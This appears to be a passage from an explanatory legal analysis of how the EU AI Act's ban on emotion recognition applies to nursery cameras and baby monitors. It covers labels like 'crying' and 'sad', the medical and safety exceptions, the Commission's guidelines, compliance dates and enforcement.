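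The ban applies to companies that sell emotion-inferring AI for workplaces or education institutions and to organisations that use it there. The European Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual place where people work, and says the ban also covers job applicants. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' anger. A school may not use emotion recognition to infer how interested its pupils are. It may track their eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software doesn't also detect anxiety.

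The law makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Helping an autistic pupil or employee qualifies, but monitoring general wellbeing doesn't, so an employer can't use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression.

Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Even a legitimate medical or safety use has to be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. The organisation also may not reuse the data for anything else. For instance, a factory that detected stress in people operating dangerous machines couldn't use the results in their performance reviews.

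### Whether a nursery is an education institution

A nursery is clearly a workplace for its staff, but the ban protects the children only if it is also an education institution. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban don't name nurseries. They include public and private institutions at all levels and set no limit on pupils' ages, which suggests that nurseries count. But they also describe education institutions as normally accredited by the education authorities, and mention certificates, which nurseries rarely give to one-year-olds, as a key feature.

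The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly include early childhood education in "educational and vocational training institutions at all levels". This phrase comes from the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as exam grading, and the ban omits "at all levels". However, the draft refers to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "educational institutions", so the Commission seems to intend the same meaning in both places.

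However, the draft describes formal education as running from primary school to university, so a nursery would qualify only by offering non-formal education, meaning a planned programme that develops skills outside the formal curriculum. A kindergarten with planned lessons and activities fits that description fairly well, but a crèche that mainly feeds babies, changes them and puts them down for naps fits it less well. A cautious vendor would assume that the ban covers both, though the guidelines give reasonably strong support only for including the kindergarten.

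### The test applied to "crying", "sad" and "negative emotion"

The answers below assume that no medical or safety exception applies. "Text" marks an answer that follows directly from the Act, and "interpretation" marks one that depends on the guidelines or an analogy.

| Label | Child in a nursery | Worker in a nursery | Baby at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Crying" | Outside the emotion rules (interpretation) | Outside the emotion rules (interpretation) | Outside the emotion rules (interpretation) |
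| "Sad" | Illegal if the nursery is an education institution (interpretation), otherwise high-risk (text) | Illegal (text) | Legal but high-risk (text) |
| "Negative emotion" | Same as for "sad" (interpretation) | Illegal (interpretation) | Legal but high-risk (interpretation) |

Suppose a nursery installs software that labels a child "crying" from the sound of the child's voice. The software uses biometric data, at least as the Commission understands the term. Recital 18 doesn't list crying among its expressions, but crying is at least as apparent as a smile or a raised voice. The software is therefore probably not an emotion recognition system, in which case the ban on using such systems in education institutions doesn't apply, whether or not the nursery is one.

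If the software labels the child "sad", it infers an emotion that the recital lists. The nursery would then need an exception if it is an education institution. The medical exception doesn't cover general wellbeing, so the nursery couldn't rely on it by arguing that staff need to know which children to comfort. The argument that sadness may reveal abuse is stronger, because safety includes a child's health. The nursery would still have to show that nothing less intrusive would work, but a cry alert or a manager walking through the room looks less intrusive.

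The recital doesn't mention "negative emotion", but its list only gives examples, and the Commission wants "emotion" interpreted widely. If the label covers sadness and anger, a vendor could only weakly defend it by saying that it measures just unpleasantness and also includes pain and tiredness. "Discomfort" would be harder to classify, because it could refer to a wet nappy or an unhappy mood.

Software that labels a worker "sad" or "angry" is easier to assess, because the ban clearly covers workplaces. But a camera meant only for the children will also film the adults. The European Commission accepts a similar overlap in places like football stadiums, where a system used to detect aggression in the crowd may also analyse the security guards. The operator has to take precautions and make sure employees don't suffer as a result. A nursery could presumably rely on this only if labelling the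 children's emotions was itself legal.

The ban doesn't prevent a manager from judging a worker by the labels a model gives to children. Counting "crying" alerts per shift doesn't involve inferring anyone's emotions, and neither does an alert for "possible abuse".

The wording of an alert about an adult can still change how the law treats it. The European Commission's 2026 draft classes police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as emotion recognition, because the software interprets physical cues as anger. By analogy, a nursery camera that labels a worker "aggressive" would probably be illegal unless the safety exception applied. An alert that reads "adult's hand may have struck child's arm" would probably fall outside the emotion rules, because it describes a movement.

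Parents can legally use a monitor at home that labels their baby "sad", but the monitor is still a high-risk system. The draft treats a smartwatch that detects whether its wearer is sad or bored as high-risk, for example, even if nobody else sees the result. The parents don't have to tell visitors about the monitor. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act's duties for "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI, don't apply to personal, non-professional use.

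A home where a nanny works is a workplace, so a company that sold parents a monitor to detect their nanny's anger would probably be breaking the law. It is less clear whether the parents would be, since they might count as private users.

### Selling "crying" and leaving the rest to the customer

A vendor could try to avoid the emotion rules by supplying only the label "crying" and letting customers conclude that the child is sad. This probably works if a person makes the whole inference. The definition depends on the AI system's purpose, and a parent who hears a cry and thinks "she's sad" isn't using AI to reach that conclusion. The broadcaster example supports this reading, because a broadcaster that counts smiles presumably cares whether its newsreaders seem cheerful.

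The approach fails if the software infers any emotion itself. If an app converts a day's crying into a "mood score" of three out of ten, it is inferring an emotion from an expression, so recital 18 no longer excludes it. Advertising could have the same effect, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material. If a vendor's software outputs "crying" but its adverts promise to reveal "when your child is unhappy", regulators would have good reason to treat the product as emotion recognition.

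A vendor could also split the product in two, with one program to detect crying and another to turn the cry log into "sad". Under the European Commission's 2026 draft, if several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, they count as one system in deciding whether they are high-risk. Asking a person to confirm each label doesn't help the vendor either, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

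The draft excludes components that are separable and don't contribute to a high-risk purpose, which makes some combinations hard to classify. For example, a nursery could paste a cry log from one company's product into another company's general chatbot and ask how each child is feeling. The chatbot would work from text, which isn't biometric data, but the text would describe the children's voices. A regulator could treat this as either two independent products or a nursery using AI to infer emotions.

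If vendors respond to the law by replacing "sad" with "crying", nursery staff will get a label they can check. But a vendor that makes this change also avoids the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, so the emotion rules don't make cry detectors more reliable.

### Disputes over the line

*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, argues that the line is too fine to apply easily. Pain and fatigue can produce facial expressions that look like emotions, and the Act doesn't distinguish emotion from mood. Telling these states apart may require examining the circumstances closely, as well as the biometric data.

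Babies are a particularly difficult case because they can't say whether they are hurt, tired or frightened. A developer could train a model on one set of crying faces and call the output "pain", which would fall outside the definition, or "fear", which would fall inside it, although the model might respond to the same lowered brows and open mouth. Lawyers could argue either way about "distress".

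The Future of Privacy Forum also identifies three other uncertainties:

- The ban mentions emotions, while the definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both, but the Forum considers the point unclear. It could matter for childcare cameras meant to predict violence.
- The ban may or may not cover a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a fall detector that also displays a child's mood.
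- The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, counts data as biometric only if it can uniquely identify someone. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, but one of its recitals links the two definitions.

The Commission's guidelines use a broader definition of biometric data than the GDPR does. In the 2026 draft, software that infers callers' emotions counts as emotion recognition whether or not it is meant to identify them. If courts adopted the GDPR's narrower definition, software that labelled a child "sad" without being able to identify the child might escape the emotion rules.

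The Act restricts emotion recognition partly because of serious doubts about its scientific basis. Recital 44 notes that the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. It also warns of discrimination and intrusion. The European Commission adds that workers and students are especially vulnerable because their employers and schools have power over them.

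There is also a practical case for excluding expressions, because a smile is much easier to verify than happiness. Without the exclusion, a phone that takes a photo when everyone smiles could become a high-risk system. Excluding fatigue keeps drowsy-driver alarms out of rules designed for more intrusive uses.

According to *Teaching without emotions*, an article on emotion recognition in education, some commentators worry that a ban based on the weak science behind emotion recognition would lose its justification if the technology became accurate. The article rejects this view because the Act sets no level of accuracy at which emotion recognition would be good enough. It argues that the Act treats the practice as intrusive in itself where one side has much more power than the other. This seems the better reading, and it means that even a perfect "sad" detector would remain illegal in a school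 unless it was used for medical or safety reasons.

The argument about power also applies to people the ban doesn't protect. A mother being assessed by social services may find it as hard to refuse emotion recognition as an employee would, but her assessment is neither work nor education. The ban therefore wouldn't cover software that inferred anger from her face during a home visit, though the law would class that software as high-risk.

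### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Rule | Who has to comply | In force since or due from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Sellers, and organisations using the system | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | Organisations using the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk emotion recognition | Mainly the companies that provide it | 2 December 2027 |

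The requirements for high-risk systems are meant to ensure that the systems work accurately, that providers assess and reduce the risks, and that people can oversee the systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards, which help companies comply, and late national arrangements for supervising and checking AI systems. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems was available by then.

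The amendment left the ban on inferring emotions in place. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page still lists this among nine prohibited practices. One of the nine, generating non-consensual intimate images, is new for December 2026.

Organisations that legally use emotion recognition already have to tell everyone exposed to it, including children. The European Commission's 2026 transparency guidelines require them to do this no later than the first exposure, even if the software analyses the recording later. A notice, an icon or a spoken message may be enough, depending on the audience. The Act doesn't require organisations to explain why they are using the system, although data protection law may.

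None of these methods would inform a baby, so the obvious substitute is to tell the parents, though that is an interpretation of the law. A notice also can't make a banned system legal, so a kindergarten that is an education institution couldn't label its children "sad" even if it put up a sign.

Families whose home monitor labels someone "sad" currently get little protection from the EU's rules on emotion recognition. The manufacturer has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, and parents don't have to tell the people being monitored that the system is in use. Data protection law still limits what the manufacturer can do with recordings.

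The guidance on nurseries could also change. Secure Privacy, which sells privacy services, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Enforcement

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, and enforcement of the rules then in force was due to begin in August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis mentions no decision under the emotion recognition ban, though an authority may have made one.

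The closest case in the analysis predates the Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse employees' and customers' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees were vulnerable because they were subordinate to the bank.

The Hungarian authority could protect customers as well as employees because the GDPR isn't limited to work and education. Parents could therefore have grounds to complain about how a company analyses their child's voice or face at home, where the AI Act's ban doesn't usually apply.
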